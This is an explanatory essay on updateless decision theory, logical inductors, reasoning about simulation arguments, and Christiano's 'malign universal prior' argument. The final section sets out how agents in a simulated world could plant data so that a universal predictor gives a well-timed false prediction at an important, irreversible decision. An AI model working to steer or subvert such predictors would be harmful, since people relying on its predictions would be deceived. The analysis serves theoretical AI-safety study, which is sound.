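But an agent might check the message. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that an agent that verified the digit would discover the lie, so it makes little sense to ask what it would have done after confirming a falsehood. One proposed repair is to compare the lengths of proofs. If the proof that the agent pays if the digit is even is much shorter than the proof that it refuses, the predictor should expect it to pay. This works best when the digit is much harder to work out than the agent's behaviour, which may be why paying seems more reasonable for a remote digit than for the parity of 1.

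### Why logical inductors are not enough

A logically updateless agent needs beliefs about facts it has not calculated. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, are an obvious source of such beliefs. However, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes two reasons why they do not readily yield a good decision theory.

An agent never sees the results of acts it does not take. Imagine an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and uses a logical inductor to estimate what each choice is worth. A rich trader in the inductor's market bets that the agent will end up with almost nothing if it takes the $10. The agent believes this and takes the $5. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, so it is void and the trader loses no money. The trader can make the same bet next time, and the agent may go on taking the $5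 forever.

The agent could experiment by occasionally taking each option at random. This might be disastrous if an option is dangerous, and the experiments can also mislead the agent. Suppose it chooses between taking 5 and taking 10, and also earns 100 times the probability that its own inductor gave to its taking the 5. An agent that reliably took the 5 would earn about 105. But the inductor cannot foresee the experiments, so whenever the agent tries the 10, it earns 5 more than if it had taken the 5. It learns to take the 10 nearly every time, and its earnings fall to little more than 10.

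The other obstacle is the lack of updatelessness. In Garrabrant's example, the agent knows whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor does not. The agent again takes 5 or 10. When the bit is 1, the agent also earns 100 if the predictor is sure that the agent would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0.

| Policy | Earnings if the bit is 0 | Earnings if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
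| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that learns from experience will always take the 10, because it cannot get the bonus when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it can no longer change what it would have done with a 0. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who are evasive even when they have nothing to hide so that they can keep a secret when they do. An ordinary Bayesian agent could solve the problem by going back to its prior and choosing a policy, but a logical inductor has no prior of this kind.

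### Too early or too late

Demski proposed a way round this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how it uses the improved prices to choose an act. For example, an agent with time for a million steps might choose its policy after the first thousand. It would then pay in the counterlogical mugging if the digit took more than a thousand steps to predict.

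This agent also does well against predictors with less computing power than its own. Suppose a predictor puts $1 million in a box if it expects you to turn down a separate $1,000. If you can simulate the predictor, you know what is in the box before you choose, so you may as well take the $1,000. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. But if you choose your policy before you can simulate the predictor, you will choose to turn down the $1,000, and a predictor that can follow your early reasoning will fill the box.

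It is hard to know when the agent should choose its policy. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. If the agent starts out pricing "the digit is odd" at 99 cents for no good reason, it will agree to pay up to $990,000 if the digit is even in return for $10,000 if it is odd, since 0.01 × 990,000 = 0.99 × 10,000. If it waits until its prices are sensible, it may already know that the digit is even and refuse to pay as little as $100. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and offers no principled way to find the right moment. Commenters discussed adding stages, so that the agent's very early beliefs would determine how it uses slightly later ones to choose the policy. This gives more protection against learning too much, but also more influence to the least informed beliefs.

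The method fails on some problems no matter when the agent chooses its policy. In one, a troll blows up a bridge only if the agent crosses it as an experiment. According to a proof sketch in Demski's post, the agent eventually convinces itself that crossing is always a bad idea and never crosses again except as an experiment.

A better theory might have the agent ignore only the information that the predictor also ignores. Demski and colleagues imagine a mugging with a coin that could have any bias, each equally likely. You watch some practice tosses before the real one. On heads, the predictor asks you for $10, and on tails, he gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. If he considers only what you would have done after those same practice tosses, you should learn from them and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, that chance is 11/12, so you should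 refuse. But if he averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay no matter which ones you saw. Demski and colleagues would like agents to handle calculations in the same way, but it is not clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

Early beliefs also have to cover questions that the agent meets only later. At any time, a standard logical inductor has prices for only a limited set of sentences. Technical work on UDT1.01, a newer version of the theory, changes the inductor so that an agent can work out later what its early beliefs would have been about any sentence. A trader betting on a sentence can look only at the prices of sentences of the same length or shorter, and only from the same day or earlier. The agent can therefore calculate any early price by solving a finite number of smaller problems.

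The early self gets extra thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. Naming the trillionth digit of pi takes only a few more symbols than naming the thousandth, so the extra time is far too short to calculate the trillionth digit, and the agent pays. If the predictor asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can see that it is and keeps its money.

UDT1.01 also limits how much the early self decides. When a choice would have mattered had things turned out differently, the agent defers to its most recent past self that did not yet know how things would turn out. It can still break the resulting promise if the direct effects of keeping it are much worse than that past self expected. The theory is incomplete because early beliefs about very long sentences remain unreliable and the new inductor does not yet fit into the decision rule.

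### The case for learning first

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this difficulty is unavoidable. Letting your choice depend on a piece of information helps you respond to the world as it is, but it also lets others exploit the way you respond. You cannot both use a piece of information and be protected from this exploitation, and which benefit is larger depends on your prior.

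The game of chicken shows how fixing a policy early can go wrong. Two drivers head straight for each other. Swerving is worth 0 to a driver, driving on while the other swerves is worth 10, and a crash is worth −100 to each. If the other driver knows that you will wait to see what they do and then respond, they will drive on, and you will swerve and get 0. But if you think there is a 95 per cent chance that the other driver will swerve, committing to driving on has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If both drivers start with that belief, both commit before thinking any further, and they crash.

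Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no need to stay ignorant, because it can take in any information and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says that the agent still has to decide in advance which information its actions should depend on, and that agents with different priors will decide differently and may come into conflict. Another commenter suggested being updateless about observations but not about calculations, so that an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between observations and calculations, or that every other agent would follow the same rule.

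Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that updateless theories give up learning for the sake of consistency. If an updateless agent's prior does not reflect reality, the agent may act on mistaken beliefs forever. It is also unclear how far back the agent should go for the beliefs it uses to choose its policy. Before it existed, it knew nothing except perhaps what pure reason could establish. If it goes back only to when it first knew some basic facts about the universe, it could apparently have made its commitments then. But Wyeth explains that a bounded agent cannot think through every possible commitment at once, so it has to work out later what it would have committed to. If it also goes back to its early beliefs about mathematics, though, it may follow a stupid strategy forever because of an early mathematical mistake.

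Wyeth suggests that an agent use evidential decision theory to choose commitments for the future, based on everything it currently knows. Such an agent would commit to paying the predictor if it expected the mugging before it knew the digit, but it would not act as if bound by commitments it had never made. This is more sensible for an agent that already knows a good deal. Wyeth concedes that a newly created agent might still bind itself while it knows almost nothing.

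### Paying for a while

Demski, who had proposed policy selection, later argued for a compromise in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). If the predictor came back every week with the same digit, and would have brought $10,000 each time had the digit been odd, a logically updateless agent would pay $100 a week forever. After two years it would have paid $10,400 for the sake of a world it knows is impossible. Demski expects many people to doubt the policy by then, though some commenters, including Dai, saw nothing wrong with paying.

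An updateless agent can also refuse to pay because of what would happen in a world it knows is not real. Suppose its prior gives a 50 per cent chance of being in a world run by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse muggings. It then refuses on Earth too, even though it can see that there are no lizards. A prior broad enough to learn from will contain many such hypotheses. Demski first wrote that an agent with a broad prior would probably not learn at all. After a commenter suggested that opposite hypotheses might cancel out, he claimed only that imaginary worlds would often influence the agent more than the real one.

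His compromise is to update the prior, but with a delay. For example, the agent might judge its policy in week 20 by the beliefs it held in week 10, and in week 40 by those it held in week 20. If it worked out the digit in week 15, it would keep paying until week 30 and then stop. It would get some of the benefit of not updating, and no early mistake would last forever. Soto answered that this only divides the decisions between the two approaches, and that the choice between them is just as stark for each decision.

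Demski also suggests treating the two possibilities as parties to a bargain. The agent starts with $500 and the predictor visits five times. A standard bargaining rule maximises the product of what each side ends up with:

| Times the agent pays | Money if the digit is even | Money if the digit is odd | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 million |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 million |
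| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 million |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 million |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice. An agent that maximised expected value would pay all five times and end up with nothing if the digit is even. *Geometric UDT*, a 2025 proposal by Demski, applies the same rule to an agent's hypotheses. If no policy is acceptable under all of them, the agent does what an ordinary learning agent would do, so its expected result under each hypothesis is never worse than that. The rule breaks down if two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, because any gain under one is then a loss under the other.

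### A consideration the agent could still investigate

An agent usually has no reason to fix its choice before looking into a decisive consideration. Even an updateless agent will investigate and then act on what it finds, as long as the answer is worth the effort and nobody is rewarding or punishing it for how it would have responded to a different answer. Soto worries about commitment races but still thinks that almost all deliberation is mostly safe.

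The answer may be different if the consideration involves someone who can predict the agent. Suppose a man threatens enormous harm unless you pay him, and you could investigate whether he is able to carry it out. If he threatens only people he predicts will pay once convinced, a policy of never paying prevents the threat, whereas a policy of investigating and paying if the threat is real invites it. But if he threatens everyone regardless, never paying could be catastrophic. You would have to judge how he picks his victims before choosing a policy, and with stakes this large, a small error in that judgement could change which policy is better.

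Updateless decision theory does not tell the agent how to make that judgement. In *Coherent Care*, Demski considers it a real drawback of the theory that someone has to supply the prior, including which mathematical truths it should already contain. A bounded agent therefore has good reason to commit early only where it already understands how learning more would harm it, and to let the commitment lapse as its beliefs improve. Even this limited commitment is of little use if the consideration is intractable, because the agent will never learn the answer that its policy would need protecting from. It still has to choose using the poor beliefs it started with.

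## What should an agent do with a simulation argument it cannot evaluate?

The chance that we live in a computer simulation could settle many choices, because work on the far future achieves nothing if someone is about to shut the simulation down. Bostrom argued in 2003 that we should take this chance seriously, and others have since strengthened his argument. But what it means for our choices depends on how many simulations exist, whom they contain and why anyone runs them, which an agent inside a simulation has almost no way to find out.

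### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom assumes that a simulated person can be conscious, and most specialists seem to agree that this is possible. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median estimate was a 90 per cent probability that a computer could in principle have subjective experiences. In *Innocence Lost* (2002), Dainton argues that we might be living simulated lives even if computers cannot be conscious.

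Bostrom also assumes that an advanced civilisation would have computing power to spare. As Carlsmith recounts, he estimated that a realistic simulation of human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. Such a computer could run at least a million histories like ours per second. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims must be true:

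- Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to reach technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilisations spend much of their computing power on simulating their own past.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Suppose only one civilisation in 1,000 reaches maturity, and only one in 1,000 of those simulates its past, but each one that does runs a billion simulations. There would then be 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, so about 99.9 per cent of people like us would be in simulations. Bostrom thinks that if you knew this, and nothing about your experiences suggested that you were an exception, you should be about 99.9 per cent sure that you are in a simulation. He first suggested dividing one's confidence evenly among the three possibilities, and in 2008 he put the chance that we live in a simulation at roughly 20 per cent.

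The arithmetic works only if the civilisations that run simulations are about as populous as the others. Suppose one civilisation has 10 people and later simulates its history 1,000 times, while another has a billion people and runs no simulations. Simulated histories then outnumber real ones 500 to 1, but only about one person in 100,000 is simulated.

### A version without the computers

Carlsmith sees two further problems with relying on estimates of computing power. First, Bostrom's simulations need less computing power because they leave out most of the detail of the stars and the inside of the Earth. But our evidence that the stars are real is at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers, and if the stars are real, we are not in one of these simulations. Second, if we live in a simulation, the physics we observe may be a poor guide to the computers running it.

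Carlsmith's own version therefore makes no claim about computing power. It starts with a group you know you belong to, such as people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history. If you knew only that you belonged to this group and that 99 per cent of its members lived in simulations, you should be 99 per cent sure that you live in one. Carlsmith argues that the rest of your evidence changes little, because details such as the books on your shelf are about as likely inside a simulation as outside one. You therefore can't believe both that nearly everyone in the group is simulated and that you are not. If you think there is a 20 per cent chance that simulated people outnumber the rest by 999,999 to 1, the chance you give to living in such a world without being simulated can be at most 1 in 5 million.

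Carlsmith imagines a scientist about to press a button that creates a billion simulated people, each with exactly the experiences she is having now. It would be odd for her to feel sure that she is the original. He thinks her certainty would be just as odd if the simulations were slightly imperfect, so that each person saw a different pattern of random specks of light.

This constraint rules out one combination of beliefs but does not tell you what to believe instead. Suppose you start out certain that you are not in a simulation, while giving a 20 per cent chance that most people like you are. Carlsmith describes several ways to repair this, including the following:

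| What you keep | Chance that most people like you are simulated | Chance that you are |
|---|---|---|
| Your estimate of how common simulations are | 20% | About 20% |
| Your confidence that you are not in one | About 0% | About 0% |
| Your view of how common they would be if you were not in one | About 100% | About 100% |

The last row comes from an argument by the philosopher Teruji Thomas. Suppose you think that, if you are not simulated, there is a 1 per cent chance that simulated people outnumber the rest by a billion to one. You must then be a billion times more likely to be a simulated person in such a world than an unsimulated person in such a world, and 10 million times more likely to be a simulated person in such a world than an unsimulated person in any world. Carlsmith replies that you could lower the 1 per cent instead, but he doesn't know which repair is best.

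It is also unclear which simulations count. If a trustworthy government announced that it would simulate a billion civilisations of squid-people and no humans, you could tell from your hands that you were not one of the squid-people. But Carlsmith points out that another species could have simulated humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid-people, and he sees no reason why your experiences would be less likely in that world.

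The simulators' purpose also affects how likely you are to be simulated. If they want entertainment, a dull life is evidence that you are not in a simulation. But if simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one, even evidence that is a million times as likely if you are unsimulated leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1 that you are simulated.

Looking for physical evidence of a simulation may not help much. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect advanced civilisations, suggests looking for signs of a finite computational grid, rounding errors in the laws of physics, or shortcuts that save computing power. Finding one would be important, but a failed search would be only weak evidence against a simulation, because the simulators Bostrom describes could edit the brain of anyone who noticed a flaw.

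### How simulations affect the value of helping now

*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) examines how the argument might affect the choice between helping now and shaping the far future. Its example of helping now is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. Its example of shaping the future is persuading people that running detailed simulations of ecosystems is wrong because the simulations would contain suffering.

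Tomasik assumes that most simulations of our period are short, since the computing power for one long simulation could run many short ones. In a short simulation, there is no far future to shape, but gravel still spares simulated insects. He also counts as a copy of you anything whose decision-making mirrors yours, so all your copies make the same choice. His model has four inputs:

- N/E is the amount of experience in the far future divided by the amount on Earth in the next century or two. Tomasik suggests that it could be more than 10³⁰.
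- T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of far-future experience, which may be more intense or easier to control. He sets it at 10⁴, which is what you get if 0.01 per cent of that experience is 100 million times as intense as ours.
- D is a discount for how much harder it is to help in the far future. He sets it at 10⁻³.
- F is the share of far-future experience that belongs to simulations of planets at our stage. He sets it at 10⁻⁶, assuming that simulations of the past make up one part in 10,000 of the total and that 1 per cent of those cover our period.

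With N/E at 10³⁰, these figures imply 10²⁴ simulated Earths for every real one. If all your copies help now, the benefit occurs about 10²⁴ times. If they all try to shape the far future, only the copy on the real Earth can succeed, but its effort is worth 10³⁰ × 10⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10³¹ times as much as one copy's help now. Dividing 10³¹ by 10²⁴ gives 10⁷, so shaping the far future is still 10 million times better. In general, the ratio is:

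Value of shaping the far future ÷ value of helping now = T × D ÷ (E/N + F)

Without simulations, a larger future would always strengthen the case for shaping it. In Tomasik's model, a larger future also contains more simulations, which weaken that case, and the two effects nearly cancel. Raising N/E from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ leaves the ratio at 10⁷.

F is the input we know least about. Tomasik says that it could be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵. The table varies F and keeps his other figures:

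| F | Simulated Earths for each real one | Far future compared with helping now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10³¹ times better |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ times better |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10⁷ times better |
| 10⁻³ | 10²⁷ | 10,000 times better |
| 1 | 10³⁰ | 10 times better |

Changing F alone moves the ratio by 30 orders of magnitude but never makes helping now the better choice. That would take a smaller T or D. Tomasik gets D by multiplying two guesses. He might be 75 per cent confident that an act meant to help now does more good than harm, but only 53 per cent confident about an act aimed at the far future. Subtracting the chance of net harm leaves 50 per cent and 6 per cent, so he discounts the far future by a factor of about 10. He discounts it by another factor of 100 because later generations may undo our work.

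Helping now is better if D is below 10⁻¹⁰. If we keep the factor of 100, that happens when his 53 per cent falls below about 50.00000025 per cent. Nobody can distinguish that from 50 per cent, and an agent who is clueless about the far future has no precise figure to use. Tomasik thinks that, after a more careful analysis, trying to improve the far future will probably still be better than helping now, but by much less than people who ignore simulations suppose.

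### Making a rough estimate

An agent could make its best estimate and act on it, as Hanson recommends in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001). He argues that any chance of living in a simulation should influence your decisions in proportion to its probability, and that you can guess why our descendants would run simulations from people's reasons for running them today. Some would be for research, but perhaps the vast majority would be for entertainment.

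For example, a simulation might recreate a party at the turn of the millennium so that one guest from the future can attend. If you knew you were in it, you would have no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would end that night and would not include Ethiopia. You would also want to keep the guest amused. You can't know that you are in this simulation, but Hanson thinks that many possible simulations would give you reason to act in similar ways. He advises people to live more for today, care less about others, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around them happy.

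The best argument for using a rough estimate is that an agent has to act on some estimate, and ignoring simulations amounts to giving them no weight. But rough estimates can lead to opposite conclusions. Hanson thinks you should care less about distant people because many of them may be crude fakes. Tomasik thinks helping others now matters more than it seemed, because your copies do the same in every simulation that contains the whole Earth. Which of them is right depends on how many simulations contain the whole Earth and how many contain only a small scene, such as a party.

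In an email exchange that Hanson (2001) posted, Hal Finney counted 21 "if"s in the essay and objected that such advice depends too heavily on what the simulators want. Robert Bradbury, in another exchange with Hanson, suggested that the simulators might be studying whether civilisations survive the arrival of very advanced technology. That would give them a reason to keep their simulations running through that period, which weakens the case for living for today. Tomasik answers that the lifetimes of companies and computer programs are usually short, with a few long ones, so he expects the same of simulations. His guess is reasonable, but it depends on the motives of people we have never observed.

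### Acting as if you are not in a simulation

An agent could instead concentrate on the possibility in which its choice matters most. Tomasik quotes a remark attributed to Michael Vassar about a man who believes he is Napoleon, when everyone else with that belief is in a mental institution. The man should still act like Napoleon, because if he is right, a lot depends on what he does.

Suppose you are 99.9 per cent sure that you live in a simulation. Helping now is worth 1 unit either way, while shaping the far future is worth a million units if you are not simulated and nothing if you are. Shaping the far future then has an expected value of 1,000 units, compared with 1 for helping now, so by ordinary expected-value reasoning you should do it even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

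If you know how many copies you have, counting what they do doesn't change this conclusion. If 999 copies are simulated and one is real, helping now produces 1,000 units in total and shaping the future produces a million, so the ratio is still 1,000. But counting what the copies do can make an enormous difference if you are unsure whether they exist.

Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody simulates our period and a 1 per cent chance that F has Tomasik's value of 10⁻⁶. If you treat yourself as a single person and leave your odds at 99 to 1, the first possibility dominates the expected value, and shaping the far future is about 10³¹ times better than helping now. If you count what all your copies do, the second possibility adds an expected 0.01 × 10²⁴ = 10²² acts of help, and the ratio falls to 10⁹. A causal reasoner who uses SIA also gets 10⁹, because SIA gives more weight to the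 possibility with more copies. A causal reasoner's position on Sleeping Beauty therefore changes the ratio by a factor of 10²².

Concentrating on the highest stakes may mean acting as if you are in a simulation. Carlsmith mentions that we might be in a simulation run in a universe where our acts could have infinite effects. If that possibility counts, it has higher stakes than any finite future on a real Earth. Tomasik warns that someone can always raise the stakes of an obscure scenario until it outweighs all others, as in Pascal's mugging. An agent that follows Vassar's advice still needs to know how much its choice matters under each hypothesis, and which hypotheses are too unlikely to consider.

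### Letting the simulators' aims cancel out

Perhaps the agent can ignore the simulators' possible aims because they favor so many conflicting actions. Hanson suggested that a simulation might be in trouble if too few people in it suspected the truth, since real history probably included some who did. Mark Walker replied that the simulators might want to study people unaware of the simulation, in which case we ought to act as if we were not in one. If these possibilities are equally likely and equally important, together they give the agent no reason to talk about simulations or to keep quiet.

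This reply lets people carry on as usual without a theory of the simulators, and it is plausible when we know of nothing that favours either side. For instance, Tomasik considers the idea that we could help our simulators by showing them how civilisations develop, and says that this gives us no clear reason to choose one action over another.

An agent that doesn't know what the simulators want can't assume that their possible aims balance out, just as it can't assume that an act's unknown long-run effects cancel. Some considerations apply whatever the simulators want. For example, short simulations take less computing power than long ones. And even if two opposing possibilities are equally likely, their stakes can differ. A simulator that would end the world if too many people suspected they were in a simulation matters far more than one that would get slightly worse data if too few did.

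The simulators' aims can also affect whether an ordinary good deed does any good. Suppose you reduce wildlife by 10 per cent to reduce suffering, and this frees computing power. Tomasik worries that the simulators might use it to run more Earths. If they run 10 per cent more, the total amount of wildlife falls by only 1 per cent, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. Your plan works if they instead run something that contains no suffering, but it increases total suffering if they run something worse. To conclude that these possibilities cancel out, you need to know how likely each one is and how much suffering it involves.

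### Denying that there is a probability to find

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that in many of these cases, rationality does not require an agent to assign any particular probability to being in a simulation. To argue this, she distinguishes two kinds of self-locating uncertainty.

If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is only superficially self-locating. Each answer describes a different way the world could be, and a biological process determined when you woke, so evidence about how people sleep can tell you which answers are likely. Adlam gives an example of pure self-locating uncertainty in *Questioning Self-Location* (2026), a shorter statement of her argument. Someone makes seven duplicates of you, each with hair dyed a different colour, and then destroys your body. None of the duplicates knows which one she is before looking in a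 mirror. All seven exist in the same world, and no process assigned you to one of them, so even a complete description of the world would not tell you your hair colour.

Adlam thinks the right probabilities in such a case depend only on what you care about. Suppose five copies of you receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each has to bet on her own number. If you want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, since two of the five will be right. If instead the copies' body masses are proportional to their numbers and you care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should all bet on 10, because the copy with that number has 10/18, or about 56 per cent, of the total mass. No experiment could show that one bet is correct, because your goal determines which is best. Adlam concludes that these probabilities only measure how much you care about each copy.

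Adlam disputes that identical copies should get equal probabilities merely because nothing favours one over another. Adlam argues that equal probabilities are right for a die when the way people throw it favours no face, which we can check by throwing it. No comparable process placed you among your copies, so you may think it unlikely that you are in a simulation, even if simulated people with exactly your experiences vastly outnumber unsimulated ones.

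Carlsmith's scientist makes this hard to accept. If everyone with her experiences believes that she is the original, one of them is right and a billion are wrong. Adlam would say that this makes it a bad way to form beliefs only if you count all their beliefs equally, and that you have to choose whose beliefs to count. Algorithmic Idealism, which *Realism about the external world* (2026) discusses, does not allow that choice. It does without the idea of a self and gives definite probabilities for which experiences will follow your present ones. On this theory, you should expect to wake up in some kinds of simulation but not in others. But an agent can use these probabilities only if it accepts the theory's rule for assigning them.

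Adlam's argument also covers only people whose experiences are exactly alike. Carlsmith's argument includes people whose experiences differ slightly, as in the specks of light example. In that case, you are partly uncertain about what the world is like, including whether it contains a simulated person with exactly your experiences. Adlam replies that the number of simulations matters much less here, because you can ask directly whether your own experiences are compatible with being in a simulation. But they seem to be, so you still have to judge how likely such experiences would be inside and outside a simulation, and you can't do that by deciding whom to care about.

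The practical problem remains even where Adlam is right. Tomasik derives his ratio in two ways, one of which only adds up what all your copies achieve and doesn't use the probability that you are in a simulation. An agent that weights every copy's achievements equally gets his ratio of 10⁷, while one that counts only what the unsimulated copy achieves gets 10³¹. Adlam's argument permits either weighting, and the first agent still needs an estimate of F.

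## What goes wrong when a predictor leaves itself out of its picture of the world?

An agent that cannot estimate how many simulations contain people like itself might use a general method of prediction. The most general known method uses the universal prior, which gives some probability to every world a computer could simulate, including worlds whose inhabitants run simulations. But this method does not account for the fact that someone collected its data, and in 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this leaves it open to manipulation.

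### Betting on short programs

Suppose a camera produces a long string of 0s and 1s and you want to predict the next one. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and choose a program for it by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, so short programs are much likelier than long ones. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that a program chosen this way prints something beginning with x. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes it as

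M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) ÷ M(x).

If only two programs fit the data so far, a 20-bit one that prints 0 next and a 23-bit one that prints 1, the shorter one gets eight times the weight. The predictor therefore gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit is 1, the predictor permanently rules out the shorter program.

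A program's length depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares a Python program that prints 0s forever with a longer one that prints ten 0s and then only 1s. After ten 0s, a predictor using Python would favour another 0, but in a contrived language the second program could be shorter. The priors for different languages converge as data come in.

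The universal prior is appealing because a predictor that uses it can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the data. Whenever the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of ½ or less, at least half of the remaining weight drops out. The true program's weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ never drops out, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the data continue.

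*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a sharper version. If K is the length of the shortest program for the data, the amounts by which the predictor's probabilities for the correct bits fall short of 1 add up to at most K × ln 2, or about 693 in this example. For random data with computable probabilities, *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that the expected sum of squared errors is at most half that.

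A weaker guarantee holds even if no program generates the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats the predictor as a weighted pool of other predictors and scores predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A member of the pool with a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can score at most 1,000 bits better than the pool, whatever the data are.

### The world that no program describes

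Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say that the computable hypotheses include essentially any conceivable natural environment. An environment that contains the predictor can be an exception.

The reason is that no program can exactly compute the prior or the predictor's predictions. If one could compute the predictions, a slightly longer program could do the same and always print a bit to which the predictor gave probability ½ or less. The predictor would then be wrong at every step on data generated by a program, which contradicts the limit on its mistakes. Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam argued that no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

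Like AIXI, the predictor is not a program, but it considers only hypotheses that are programs, so it cannot consider a world in which a machine computes its exact predictions and acts on them. The mathematician Leonid Levin's version of the theory also admits hypotheses that a computer can only approximate from below, including the prior itself. But a prediction is a ratio of two quantities approximated this way, and lower bounds on both do not determine the ratio, so the theory still excludes a machine that always does the opposite of what the predictor expects.

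In such a world only Sterkenburg's weaker guarantee still applies. The predictor also cannot use the fact that somebody built it and is feeding it data. Its hypotheses treat the data as if they could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that predict themselves as part of the world, but Christiano's argument concerns the original predictor.

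### How strangers could get into the prior

Christiano called the universal prior "malign", meaning that agents with aims of their own could control much of its weight. Suppose people are about to make an important decision using the predictor, and have given it a long camera record, x. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A program that explains x by describing the physical world needs the laws of physics, the starting conditions, and a "pointer" that picks out the camera and turns what happens there into bits. The pointer may be long.
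2. Other short programs also produce huge worlds in which life evolves. Such a program does not have to describe the life, only the simple laws that lead to it.
3. Some of the inhabitants may want to influence other worlds. They could work out which places in their own world a short program would be likely to copy to its output, and write messages there.
4. They could simulate other simple worlds, find people who are about to rely on the universal prior, and write out the record those people will use, followed by a continuation of their own choosing. The program that runs their world and copies out this message then fits x perfectly.
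5. They could go on predicting correctly until the decision they care about, and then give a false prediction.

What Christiano calls the anthropic update makes this more than a remote possibility. The strangers can infer that somebody feeds the record they need to match to a universal predictor at an important moment. The predictor cannot infer this, because none of its hypotheses is about being consulted. Suppose picking out one camera from every place in the universe takes 800 bits, but the strangers need to consider only a million important decisions. Choosing one of a million takes 20 bits, so they save 780. That saving helps offset the bits needed to specify their own world and the place where the program reads their message.

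If the strangers' explanation ends up 50 bits shorter than the physical one, it starts with about 10¹⁵ times the weight. Both explanations fit x, so the record doesn't change that ratio. The argument doesn't require every such civilisation to try this. If only one in 1,000 would, the strangers' explanation needs about 10 more bits.

The limit on mistakes does not rule this out, because it restricts how many mistakes the predictor makes, not when. A limit of 1,000 mistakes still allows one well-timed false prediction. If people make many similar decisions and see how each turns out, the predictor gives the strangers less weight every time they lie. The danger is therefore greatest for a decision that people cannot check or reverse.

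Critics reply that the strangers cannot see where their program takes its output from, or how it turns marks into bits. For every program that reads a certain mark as 1, an equally short one reads it as 0. Christiano answers that this matters less than it seems, because the strangers write the entire record followed by their chosen bit. A program that swaps 0s and 1s gets the record wrong and is ruled out, so any program that remains outputs the last bit as they intended. The strangers still have to guess which places a program might read, but they can write in many at once.

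### Comparing the lengths

LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts that develop or dispute the argument. Wei Dai makes the most explicit comparison of program lengths, and Wyeth (2025) quotes him at length in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth calls the predictor's users' world Predictoria and the strangers' world Adversaria. Dai assumes that both worlds have the same laws and that the strangers build physical replicas of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments.

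| Part of the program | If the data come from the real Predictoria | If the data come from a replica in Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | The shared laws | The shared laws |
| Starting conditions | Predictoria's | Adversaria's |
| Pointer | To the planet | To the replica |

Adversaria's technology adds nothing to the second program, because the technology develops from the starting conditions. Dai concludes that each replica has roughly the same weight as the original, so a trillion replicas would together far outweigh it, as long as civilisations like Adversaria are not too rare.

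According to a reply under Wyeth's post, running a trillion simulations doesn't multiply the weight by a trillion. A program has to specify which simulation it refers to, which takes about 40 bits and divides its weight by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. This cancels the gain from the extra copies, so Adversaria's advantage comes only from having a shorter pointer.

Dai adds that Adversaria can abandon a replica after interfering with it and start another from up-to-date data, so Adversaria's weight need not fall as Predictoria's observations accumulate. Wyeth thinks it must fall eventually, because the program also has to name the moment of interference. At most about a million moments have names shorter than 20 bits, however long history lasts, so such moments become rare over time. But this happens very slowly, so Adversaria might remain a threat for many years, especially around important events.

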